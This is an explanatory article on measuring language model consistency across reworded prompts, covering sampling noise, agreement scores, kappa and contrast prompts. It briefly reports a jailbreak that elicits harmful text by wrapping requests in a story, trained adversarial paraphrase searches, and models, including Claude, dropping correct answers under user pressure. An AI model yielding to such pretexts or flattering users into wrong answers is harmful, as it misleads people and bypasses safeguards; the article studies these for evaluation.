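# Cross-prompt agreement and embedding similarity as measures of language model consistency

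## What a consistency test is and what its score is taken to show

A consistency test checks whether a language model gives the same answer to the same question asked in different words. Researchers like these tests partly because users rarely phrase questions the way a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) does, and partly because measuring agreement needs no answer key. The result is usually a single number. People take a high score to show that wording makes no difference, that the answers are right, and sometimes that the model has settled beliefs or values.

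Take one question in five wordings:

- What is the capital of Australia?
- Which city is Australia's capital?
- Name the capital city of Australia.
- Australia has its capital in which city?
- I need the name of Australia's capital. What is it?

These prompts form a paraphrase set, meaning they ask for the same thing in different words. Writing such a set takes more care than it seems to. "Where does the government sit?" could be a sixth way to ask for the capital of Australia, but it wouldn't work for the Netherlands, because the capital is Amsterdam and the government sits in The Hague.

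The tester then collects an answer to each prompt. Suppose the model replies "Canberra", "Canberra.", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "It's Canberra". The tester needs a rule for what counts as the same answer. All five answers differ if the characters must match exactly, but four agree if only the city name counts.

Next the tester reduces the comparisons to one number, the cross-prompt agreement. If four of five answers match, six of the ten possible pairs agree, so the score is 0.6. The tester may instead use the share of the most common answer, which gives 0.8. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists the share of agreeing pairs and the frequency of the most common claim, alongside scores from a second language model acting as judge and scores from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place related texts near each other. "80 percent consistent" therefore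 means little without the formula, and most of the problems start with interpreting the number.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) established much of the test's current form in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They had models fill in blanks. A consistent model should name the same network after "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on". The researchers assembled 328 such patterns for 38 relations, such as where a person was born or who makes a product, and measured how often pairs of patterns produced the same answer. The best model, BERT-large, scored 61.1 percent, even though it only had to choose from a list of candidate answers.

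Later studies used multiple-choice questions and then free-text answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite benchmark questions and discarded rewrites that failed a check for equal meaning. They then collected free-text answers from 13 models and labelled each answer. For some models, up to 47 percent of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting labels.

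The meaning of that figure depends on the labels, which for factual questions were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". If the question is what the capital of Australia is, a model that answers Sydney to one wording and Melbourne to another gets "incorrect" twice and counts as consistent, while a model that answers Sydney once and otherwise declines to answer counts as inconsistent. One small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, had conflicting labels in 47 percent of its sets on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. Its average accuracy was 0.9 percent, so most of those conflicts must be between wrong answers and declined ones. For mathematics, Faghih and colleagues also ran a version that treats different wrong numbers as different answers.

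### Why the same prompt can produce different answers

Wording can change an answer, and so can sampling. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random with those probabilities as weights.

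A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model gives Canberra 0.8 and Sydney 0.2 at temperature 1. Canberra rises to about 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 0.67 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software skips the draw and always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) shows the effect of temperature on whole answers. Models proposed travel destinations for two personas at three airports, and the spread of answers grew with temperature in all six combinations.

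Sampling can make answers differ across prompts even when wording has no effect. Suppose that under each of the five wordings, a model at temperature 1 answers Canberra with probability 0.8 and Sydney with probability 0.2. Two answers then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and all of the disagreement comes from sampling. To control for this, a tester can run one unchanged prompt several times and measure how often the answer stays the same. This is repeat agreement, which many papers call self-consistency. Cross-prompt agreement is evidence of a wording effect only if it is lower than repeat agreement.

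Faghih and colleagues instead used deterministic decoding to keep sampling noise out. That is reasonable, but greedy decoding preserves only the top choice. If a change in wording lowered the probability of Canberra from 0.95 to 0.55, the greedy answers would still agree, yet they could disagree after a trivial drop from 0.51 to 0.49.

Greedy decoding does not guarantee identical output. In an experiment described in its post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

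The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes the last digits of the token scores, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also explains. The model then generates all later tokens from a different text. When Thinking Machines used the same order of additions for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

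How much this matters depends on the task and the comparison rule. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one fixed prompt in five batch conditions, one of which diverged, at token 58. This shows that divergence can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), greedy outputs differed as strings about 1 to 7 percent of the time, yet a language-model judge found the same meaning in over 99 percent of cases. Long chains of reasoning are more easily affected. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, under greedy decoding, one reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of up to 9 percent across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. The variation almost vanished with more precise arithmetic.

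Testers cannot change the temperature of some commercial models. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quoted an error message rejecting any temperature other than the default of 1. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. With such models, testers can tell sampling noise from an effect of wording only by repeating runs.

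### Three claims from one score

Suppose now that the five answers agree perfectly and the score is 1.0. People draw three quite different claims from a result like this:

- The answer does not depend on wording.
- The answer is correct.
- The model has a stable disposition, meaning a belief, value or tendency that will also show itself in other situations.

Perfect agreement can show that wording made no difference without showing that the answer is correct or that the model has a settled view. Suppose all five answers are "Sydney". Wording made no difference, at least across these five prompts, but the answer is wrong. If the user then replies "I think it's Melbourne" and the model switches to Melbourne, the five identical answers did not come from a settled view about Australia's capital.

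A language model can answer consistently and still be wrong. When Elazar and colleagues gave BERT-large three wordings of a sentence about who created Yahoo! Messenger, it filled in "Microsoft" every time, although the product's name contains the right answer. Their definition allows for this: "consistency does not require the answers to be factually correct". They also scored a dummy model that always gives the most common answer for a relation, whatever the subject, and it was 100 percent consistent and 23.1 percent accurate. When they trained a smaller BERT to give consistent answers without its ordinary training objective, consistency on new relations rose from 58.2 to 80.8 percent, while accuracy fell from 45.6 to 16.9 percent. Larger and newer models show a milder form of this mismatch between consistency and accuracy. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of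 LLMs* (2025) reports that some models answered very consistently across paraphrases, often with low accuracy.

Agreement is still some evidence of correctness. BERT-large's answers agreed 65.2 percent of the time on facts for which at least one pattern had produced the correct answer, compared with 48.1 percent on facts for which no pattern had. But this is a tendency across many questions, and it does not show that any single answer is correct.

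*Not One Belief* (2026) reports changes like the switch to Melbourne in the second turn of a conversation. Asking again almost never corrected a wrong answer, but stating the right answer often did. That could be sensible, since a model should accept a correction. However, stating a plausible wrong answer also changed many correct answers to incorrect ones, and a bare "I think that's wrong" unsettled answers without moving them toward any particular alternative. Two of the models usually copied the user's stated answer word for word. These results show that an answer can stay the same when the question is repeated and still change when the user suggests a different one. They do not show directly that this happens on items with high cross-prompt agreement, because asking again is different from rewording the question.

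*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) includes a conversation log with an easier question. Claude 4.5 correctly picked Mars as the Red Planet, then changed its answer to Venus when it was told that most people disagreed. One log can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a model that knows an answer and gives it won't necessarily keep giving it.

### Reliability and construct validity

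If a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too heavy, a person who weighs 70 kilograms will see 72 every time. The readings are all wrong, but the scale is highly reliable in the sense that it gives the same reading for the same weight.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, bring this way of thinking from the social sciences into computing. They compare reliability to precision in statistics and validity to lack of bias. In their example of measuring height, each reading equals the true height plus an error, and the average of many readings approaches the truth if the ruler is unbiased. On the faulty scale, each reading equals the true weight plus 2 kilograms plus a small random error, so averaging a thousand readings removes the random error but not the 2 kilograms. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same distinction between random and systematic error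 to language models used as judges.

Cross-prompt agreement is a kind of reliability in which the wording varies rather than the time. Adding more paraphrases gives a better estimate of how much wording matters, but if the model wrongly answers "Sydney" to all of them, the extra prompts won't reveal the error. Low agreement is more informative about errors. If a question has one right answer and the model gives two incompatible ones, we know at least one is wrong even without an answer key. Similarly, we can distrust a teacher's scores without knowing how well he teaches if they change drastically from one year to the next. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

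A known weight can expose a faulty scale, and an answer key can expose a wrong answer like "Sydney", but dispositions are harder to check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a belief or value is what measurement theorists call a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is said to measure. Using cross-prompt agreement to measure settled values is like using a scale to measure health, where recalibrating the scale would not help. It would help to show that the score rises and falls with other measures of the same property (convergent validity) and does not merely track something else, such as a habit of giving one stock answer (discriminant validity). Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity comes in degrees and needs argument as well as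 data.

That evidence is often missing from language model testing in general. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4 percent offered evidence of construct validity and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. They also recommend including reworded versions of test items. Rewording makes a mathematics test, for example, less dependent on one lucky phrasing, which is a much more modest goal than revealing what a model believes.

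Some researchers treat a consistency score as evidence of what a model believes. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) start from the difficulty of telling whether answers reflect "stable internal beliefs or superficial pattern matching". They put a neutral sentence before a question and measure how far the distribution of answers shifts. For example, a remark that artists may release an EP in any year precedes a question about which EP Rosalía released in 2019. Across six benchmarks, answers that shifted less were more likely to be correct. The experiments compare the score with correctness, not with any separate measure of belief, so the step from stability to belief rests on the argument that a model which really affirms an answer should withstand cross-examination.

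In *Output Convergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, David Björling (2025) proposed agreement across small changes of input, random seeds and contexts as a safety metric. It could be computed, for instance, as the size of the largest consistent subset of outputs divided by the total number of outputs. The post contains no such computation. Its evidence consists of excerpts in which Claude wrote harmful text under a pretext, plus "10-20 trials" of a separate technique that wraps the user's request in a story about a careful AI. Björling notes that some propaganda themes in the excerpts recurred from session to session, but a metric based on agreement would raise the model's score for that repetition. The forum's moderators rejected the post, citing its reliance on AI-written text and insufficient quality.

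## Writing prompts that should, and should not, change the answer

A simple check on a pair of paraphrases is whether every correct answer to one would also be correct for the other. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Name the capital city of Australia" pass this check. Pairing either with "What is Australia's main city?" fails it, because Sydney would be a reasonable answer to that question.

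Testers change prompts in roughly five ways:

| Change | Example | Does the question stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Writing "Q:" before the question | Yes |
| Option order | Listing Sydney before Canberra instead of after it | Yes, but the letter of the right option may change |
| Wording | "Which city is Australia's capital?" | Usually |
| Tone | "Hey, what's Australia's capital again?" | Usually for facts, less often for advice |
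| Framing | "In my novel, Australia never built Canberra. What is its capital?" | Often not |

Format and option order are the safest things to change when the answer should stay the same. If the order changes, the tester should compare the text of the chosen options, not their letters. If the option "Canberra" moves from B to C, a model that picks B both times has changed its answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* kept the options in their original order so that only the wording varied.

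*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested changes to vocabulary and sentence structure separately. Swapping in synonyms lowered scores for nearly all models and tasks, while changing the sentence structure had mixed effects and sometimes raised scores. A model may therefore look more consistent when the paraphrases change only sentence structure than when they use new vocabulary.

Tone shouldn't matter when a question has one right answer. In *RCScore*, Jang, Ahn and Shin rewrote reasoning problems in several instruction styles and found that accuracy shifted by up to 16.7 percentage points, which is a fault because the solutions had not changed. Tone can matter in requests for advice, because a frightened message about a headache gives the model information that a calm one does not, so a good reply may differ.

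A hypothetical or fictional frame can turn a prompt into a different question, so a changed answer may be the right one. If a prompt asks what Australia's capital would be had Canberra never been built, Melbourne is a sensible answer. Someone who asks whether to gamble their savings should probably be told "no", but if the gambler is a character in a comedy, "yes" may make a better story.

### Yes/no questions

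Yes/no questions are easy to score but hard to paraphrase. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) tested four changes: replacing a word with a synonym, replacing it with an antonym, adding a phrase asking for agreement, and adding a stronger version of such a phrase. Many models answered "yes" more often when these phrases were added, and antonyms were especially likely to make answers inconsistent. The team's earlier study, *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (2025), compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before and after such changes. Showing the model a few worked examples first reduced the effect.

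Prompts that differ by an antonym need their own scoring rule. Replacing "open" with "closed" in "Is the shop open?" should turn a "yes" into a "no", so the tester has to count opposite answers as agreement. This rule works only for exact opposites. If the soup is lukewarm, "no" is the right answer to both "Is the soup hot?" and "Is the soup cold?"

Phrases that seek agreement can also change the question. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, gave 106 models 20 decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and asked about both options so that a model's own preference would cancel out. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than "Luna is the better choice, right?" in 103 models, by 27.3 points on average. Part of this gap may be legitimate, because the "maybe" version can mean "might Luna be better?", and "yes" could be right for both names. When the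 sentence was "I should go with Luna", which leaves less room for that reading, the gap fell to 20.6 points.

The neutral questions weren't equivalent either. Models said "yes" to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48 percent of the time and to "Should I go with Luna?" 71 percent of the time. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because both names can be good enough but only one can be better. The measured effect of "right?" also depended on the neutral question. Adding "right?" lowered agreement by 7.1 points in the first case and 17.0 in the second. This complicates comparison with Takayama and colleagues' result, as does the age of the models. Parikh found that in five of six model families, adding "right?" to the claim that Luna was better made the newest releases agree less, whereas the oldest agreed about as much or more.

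Saying "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. The question was the same except that "it" replaced the name. Some increase is defensible because liking a name is a reason to choose it, whereas "I've settled on Sydney" would be no reason to change an answer about Australia's capital.

Even without such phrases, a "yes" or "no" may not reveal what the model has decided. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, presented ten models with 20 moral dilemmas in about 1.35 million trials. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the action when "yes" means support, and p₋ the probability that it supports the action when "no" means support. Huang then calculates:

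- stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1
- bias: b = p₊ − p₋

A model that always supports the action has p₊ = p₋ = 1, so its stance is 1 and its bias is 0. A model that always says "no" has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −1. If every prompt in a set is a paraphrase of "do you approve?", both models score perfect agreement.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off came close to the model that always answers "no", with a bias of −0.91 when "yes" was the first option printed. Huang also tested the prompts with "no" printed first, and attributed −0.70 of the bias to the answer word and −0.21 to its position. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found a lean toward "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

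Reversing the question can miss a bias, however, because a lean toward affirming can be hidden by a lean away from the word "yes". GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning turned off had a bias of only −0.08 with ordinary yes/no answers. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and balanced the letters and their order, the model's bias toward affirming whatever the question proposed was 0.42, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

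### Generating and filtering paraphrases

Writing thousands of paraphrases by hand is impractical, so testers usually have a language model do it. Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini each original question with an instruction on how to vary it. Some instructions were structural, such as reordering clauses or switching between active and passive voice. Others specified a formal, casual, polite, confident, neutral, supportive or inquisitive tone.

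They then removed paraphrases that were too similar to the original, which meant any with an overlap score of 0.8 or higher. The score is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the shorter text. "Name the capital city of Australia" shares four of its six words with "What is the capital of Australia?", so it scores 0.67 and is kept. "The capital of Australia is what?" scores 1.0 and is removed. "Please tell me, what is the capital of Australia?" also scores 1.0 because it contains the whole original, so the filter excludes a kind of rewording that users often produce.

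Next, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the two questions had the same meaning and assumptions and were interchangeable. The same model had written the paraphrases, so it might miss its own mistakes. A smaller model therefore also tested for entailment. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. For example, "she bought a red car" entails "she bought a car", but not the other way round. Entailment had to score at least 0.75 in both directions, which helps catch added or missing details. Questions are neither true nor false, so the score is only a rough sign that both contain the same conditions.

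Finally, five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4 percent of pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on 98.0 percent from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Agreement on the other two datasets was between these figures.

Faghih and colleagues call their results lower bounds on instability, since real users vary their wording more than these paraphrases do. But faulty paraphrases can inflate measured instability by adding disagreement that the model didn't cause. GSM8K questions had 8.44 paraphrases on average. If 7.6 percent were faulty and spread at random, about half of the sets would contain at least one faulty paraphrase (1 − 0.924^8.44 ≈ 0.49). This matters most for scores that a single odd answer can change.

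However, a faulty paraphrase may not change the answer, and human reviewers make mistakes too. The team also tested a stricter rule that required a second judge to accept each GSM8K paraphrase. Agreement with the human reviewers rose to about 97.7 percent, and the main findings held. This rule left 7.30 paraphrases per question with GPT-5 as the second judge and 4.37 with GPT-5.4-mini.

Keeping only paraphrases whose embeddings are close to the original prompt's can inflate a consistency score. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. Embeddings reflect shared words and topic as well as meaning. If the original is "What is the capital of Australia?", then "What is the capital of Austria?" may be closer to it than "Which city is the seat of Australia's federal government?", although only the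 federal government question has the same answer as the original. A strict threshold therefore tends to discard valid paraphrases with new vocabulary and keep near-copies, which give the model almost the same input and so make its answers agree more often.

*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much near-copies can matter. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B's paraphrases kept the meaning 98.7 percent of the time but scored only 0.48 for diversity. DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases kept the meaning 96.4 percent of the time and scored 0.88. Qwen3-8B then answered up to eight paraphrases of each question in another factual dataset. It answered all of them correctly for 10.8 percent of questions when it had written the paraphrases itself, and for 5.7 percent when DeepSeek-V3 had. Some of the difference may come from Qwen3-8B's familiarity with its own phrasing. The experiment compared paraphrase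 generators, not embedding filters, but near-copies should have much the same effect wherever they come from.

### Average-case and worst-case tests

An average-case test draws paraphrases at random and measures how often the answer changes, while a worst-case test looks for any paraphrase that changes it. The average-case test is better for estimating what ordinary users will experience. The worst-case test matters more if one wrong answer would do serious harm or if somebody might search for a wording that makes the model fail.

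Yu and colleagues trained a model to carry out such a search. The model writes a group of paraphrases for each question, and DeepSeek-V3 checks their meaning. A paraphrase that changes the meaning gets no reward. In the first stage of training, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning gets a larger reward the more it differs from the rest of its group in both wording and embedding. In the second stage, it gets a reward only if it also makes a small question-answering model give a wrong answer.

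The test covered only questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 answered 9.9 percent incorrectly after one paraphrase and 26.0 percent incorrectly on at least one of five paraphrases. If every question had been equally likely to fail and failures had been independent, the second figure would have been about 41 percent (1 − 0.901⁵), so the failures were concentrated in certain questions. Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, did far worse on TruthfulQA, where it answered 48.0 percent incorrectly after one paraphrase and 87.0 percent incorrectly on at least one of five.

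These numbers depend on the searcher and on the number of attempts. More attempts can only raise a worst-case failure rate, so a rate based on five paraphrases isn't comparable with one based on fifty. The training also rewards any paraphrase that changes the meaning but still passes the judge. In a sample of 100 TruthfulQA questions, human reviewers accepted 83 percent of first paraphrases, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5 percent on the full set. A gap of a few points matters little for Qwen2.5-3B but could matter for GPT-5, whose failure rate after one paraphrase on TruthfulQA was only 6.2 percent.

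The special training may not be essential either. With the same instructions but no such training, DeepSeek-V3 wrote paraphrases that misled another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 50.8 percent of TruthfulQA questions at the first attempt, compared with 45.5 percent for the trained searcher. After five attempts the two rates were almost equal. The instructions suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, so the results are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see these errors.

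### What a set of agreeing answers can show

Suppose the model gives the same answer to the original question and to every paraphrase in a random sample. How many other paraphrases could still change its answer? If a fraction p of the whole population would do so, the chance that n random paraphrases all agree with the original is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

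p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. The bound is about 10 percent for 30 paraphrases and about 1 percent for 300. The approximation is poor for very small samples. The exact formula gives 31 percent for eight paraphrases and 45 percent for five, so a model that gives the same answer to five paraphrases could still change its answer on nearly half of all paraphrases.

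The bound also applies only to the population that the tester sampled. If GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and a filter removed some, that population is the set of paraphrases this process would produce, which may not include hurried messages with spelling mistakes. The draws should be independent as well. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* asked GPT-4o mini for five different paraphrases in a single request, so each could depend on the ones before it.

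Testing more questions improves only the estimate of the average disagreement rate. If 300 random questions, each with one random paraphrase, produce no disagreement, the average rate is probably below 1 percent, but a few questions could still be very unstable.

### Contrast prompts

A model can reach perfect agreement while ignoring most of the question. If it answers "Canberra" whenever a prompt contains "capital" and "Australia", it will pass every paraphrase test on Australia's capital. But it will get "What is the capital of Western Australia?" wrong, because the answer is Perth. That question is a contrast prompt, which looks much like another prompt but should receive a different answer. The dummy model of Elazar and colleagues, which gave the same answer whatever the subject, would fail such a test.

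*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) includes both kinds of test in CheckList, a method for finding errors in language software. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, while a directional expectation test makes a change that should alter the answer in a known way. For example, a program that detects duplicate questions should match "How many people are there in England?" with "What is the population of England?", but not if "England" is replaced with "Turkey" in only one of them.

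CheckList also includes small sets of questions with known answers. A version of BERT that was 91.1 percent accurate at detecting duplicate questions failed on 98.0 percent of pairs like "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" RoBERTa, a related model with almost the same overall accuracy, failed on 34.4 percent of them.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had experts make small changes to items from ten datasets, usually so that the right answer changed. One caption described two chow dogs face to face in a picture, and changing "two" to "three" made it false. Models scored up to 25 percent lower on the changed items. The team also proposed a stricter score called contrast consistency, in which a model gets credit for a group of related items only if it gets every one right.

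That score needs an answer key. Without one, the tester can check only that the answer changes, so a model that answers "Sydney" for the capital of Western Australia would pass. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model is sound, because nobody can write every nearby question. The 3/n bound doesn't apply here because experts choose the changes instead of drawing them at random.

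Gardner and colleagues advised against writing contrast prompts automatically, because a program that could write them would usually have to be able to do the task already. Language models have since made this more practical. *RaCoT* (2025) has a model reuse a question's vocabulary and structure but change one detail so that the answer is verifiably different. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) has a model rewrite a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes correct, while the options stay the same.

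*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both paraphrases and contrast prompts, including for model editing, which changes a single fact in a trained model. If an edit makes Perth the capital of Australia, the model should answer "Perth" however the question about Australia's capital is phrased, but should still answer "Wellington" when asked for New Zealand's capital.

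Contrast prompts need as much checking as paraphrases. *LANTERN* (2026) makes small edits that reverse an instruction. One original prompt is for a reply "in all lowercase letters" with no capitals. The edited version forbids lowercase letters, and the expected reply is in capitals, but the prompt still includes the original request for all lowercase letters. A model that replies in lowercase fails, even though it has followed one of two contradictory instructions.

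## Scoring agreement between short answers

It is easy to tell which answers match when they are as short as a city name, a letter or "yes", but there are at least six common ways to turn the matches into a score. If a model answers ten wordings of one question and gives answer A eight times and answer B twice, it can look fairly stable or not stable at all, depending on which score is used.

### Six scores for ten answers

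Ten answers form 45 pairs. The A answers match each other in 28 of these and the B answers in one, so pairwise agreement, the share of pairs that match, is 29/45, or 0.64. If answer k appears nₖ times among N answers, the formula is:

pairwise agreement = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Pairwise agreement estimates how often two users who phrase the question differently would get the same answer. The modal share, which is the share of the most common answer, is 0.8. The modal share is more useful for a system that will ask the question in several wordings and take a majority vote.

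Entropy measures how widely the answers spread. If pₖ is the share of answers that are k, the entropy is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ bits. It is 0 when all the answers match and 1 when two answers split evenly, and here it is 0.72. Entropy also rises when the minority answers differ from each other, which the modal share ignores:

| Score | Eight A, two B | Eight A, one B, one C |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 0.64 | 0.62 |
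| Modal share | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Entropy | 0.72 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Flip rate, if the original wording got A | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails |

The flip rate is the share of rewordings whose answer differs from the answer to the original wording. The same set of answers can give very different flip rates, depending on which answer the original got. Suppose a model answers an original question and nine rewordings, giving A eight times and B twice. If the original got A, two of the nine rewordings differ from it and the flip rate is 0.22. If the original got B, eight differ and the rate is 0.89.

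Some papers use "flip rate" for a stricter measure, the share of questions where at least one paraphrase changes the answer. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives both versions. If one of four paraphrases flips the answer, the pair-level rate for that question is 25 percent, but the question-level rate is 100 percent. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests models on yes/no questions about medical images, uses the question-level rate. On 500 questions, that rate had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of all pairs that disagree, and both scores ranked the models in the same order. The choice may therefore matter little for ranking models, even though it changes the numbers a lot. *PSF-Med* also excluded between 3.2 and 8.7 percent of responses, including refusals and hedges such as "possibly", so a change from "yes" to "possibly"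 doesn't count as a flip.

Faghih and colleagues use another measure, the mismatch rate, which is the share of questions for which the original wording gets a different answer from the majority of wordings. GPT-3.5 had a mismatch rate of 21.8 percent on SimpleQA, while 39.8 percent of the paraphrase sets in the same responses contained at least two different labels.

Unanimity is the strictest test. A model passes a question only if all its answers match, so it fails with eight A and two B, and also with nine A and one B. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) calls the share of questions that fail this test the "ambiguity" of a benchmark. It also uses pairwise agreement across prompts but calls it self-consistency, a term many other papers use for repeat agreement. Its definition draws two prompts at random. If the same prompt can be drawn twice, the score for eight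 A and two B is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 instead of 0.64.

Ambiguity can rise but not fall as the tester adds prompts, because a question that has already received two different answers stays ambiguous. Suppose 5 percent of all possible wordings would change the answer to each question in a benchmark. With n random prompts, the expected ambiguity is 1 − 0.95ⁿ − 0.05ⁿ, which is 40 percent for 10 prompts, 64 percent for 20 and 92 percent for 50. The expected pairwise agreement is about 0.9 in all three cases.

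Ganesh and colleagues used 50 prompt variants for TruthfulQA, 20 for a medical benchmark and 10 for one based on Wikipedia, so their ambiguity scores are fine for comparing models on one benchmark but don't show which benchmark produces the most unstable answers. A tester could make that comparison fairer by calculating ambiguity from random groups of ten prompts on every benchmark. Even then, the variants would differ in kind, because some reordered example questions or answer options and others were paraphrases.

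### Agreement by chance

A model that answers yes/no questions at random, with equal odds, gives the same answer to two paraphrases half the time, so 50 percent agreement is not evidence of consistency. With five paraphrases, at least four of its answers would match for 37.5 percent of questions, and at least three would always match because there are only two options.

Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. If P is the average pairwise agreement over all questions and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then:

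κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

To get Pₑ, the tester pools all answers to all questions, calculates each answer's share, squares the shares and adds the squares. A model that ignored the questions and drew answers at random in those proportions would have a kappa of about 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, unless the model gives the same answer to every question.

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) reported both raw agreement and kappa. They asked language models which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should save, such as a boy or an elderly man. To test consistency, they wrote five paraphrases of each prompt and ran two versions of Llama 3 on them in 14 languages at temperature zero. At least four of the five paraphrases agreed for 75.9 percent of the dilemmas, and pairs of paraphrases agreed 81 percent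 of the time. Kappa was 0.56, which is moderate agreement under a 1977 convention that sets the threshold for moderate at 0.4 and for substantial at 0.6.

A chance level of about 0.57 would explain the drop from 0.81 to 0.56, since (0.81 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.56. A model would reach that level by picking one option 68 percent of the time and the other 32 percent. This estimate is rough because Jin and colleagues averaged kappa over pairs of paraphrases. But if answers were random with those proportions, at least four out of five would match for 53 percent of dilemmas, so 75.9 percent is less impressive than it sounds.

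Two models that change their answers equally often can have very different kappas, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Suppose both models have a pairwise agreement of 0.92. If the first says "yes" and "no" equally often, its kappa is 0.84. If the second says "yes" 95 percent of the time, chance alone would produce an agreement of 0.905, so its kappa is only 0.16. The second model's low kappa means that its agreement is weak evidence that it responds to the content of the questions.

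Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when there are few possible labels, as with yes/no questions. If a benchmark asks for the capitals of 100 countries, each city makes up only a small share of the pooled answers. Chance agreement is then close to zero, and kappa is almost the same as raw agreement.

### Changes in probability behind identical answers

All these scores depend on the answers alone, so under greedy decoding they miss a drop in the probability of "Canberra" from 0.95 to 0.55. In *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024), the researchers proposed an index that also registers this kind of change. For each pair of prompts, it takes the answer to one prompt and compares how probable that answer is under both. With N prompts xᵢ and their answers yⱼ, where yⱼ is Lⱼ tokens long, the sensitivity for one question is:

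ψ = [1 / (N(N − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · |log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)|

POSIX is the average of ψ over all questions. In the Canberra example, the natural logarithms of 0.95 and 0.55 differ by 0.547. This difference is the same in both directions, so ψ is 0.547 if the answer is one token long. If the probabilities had been equal, ψ would have been 0.

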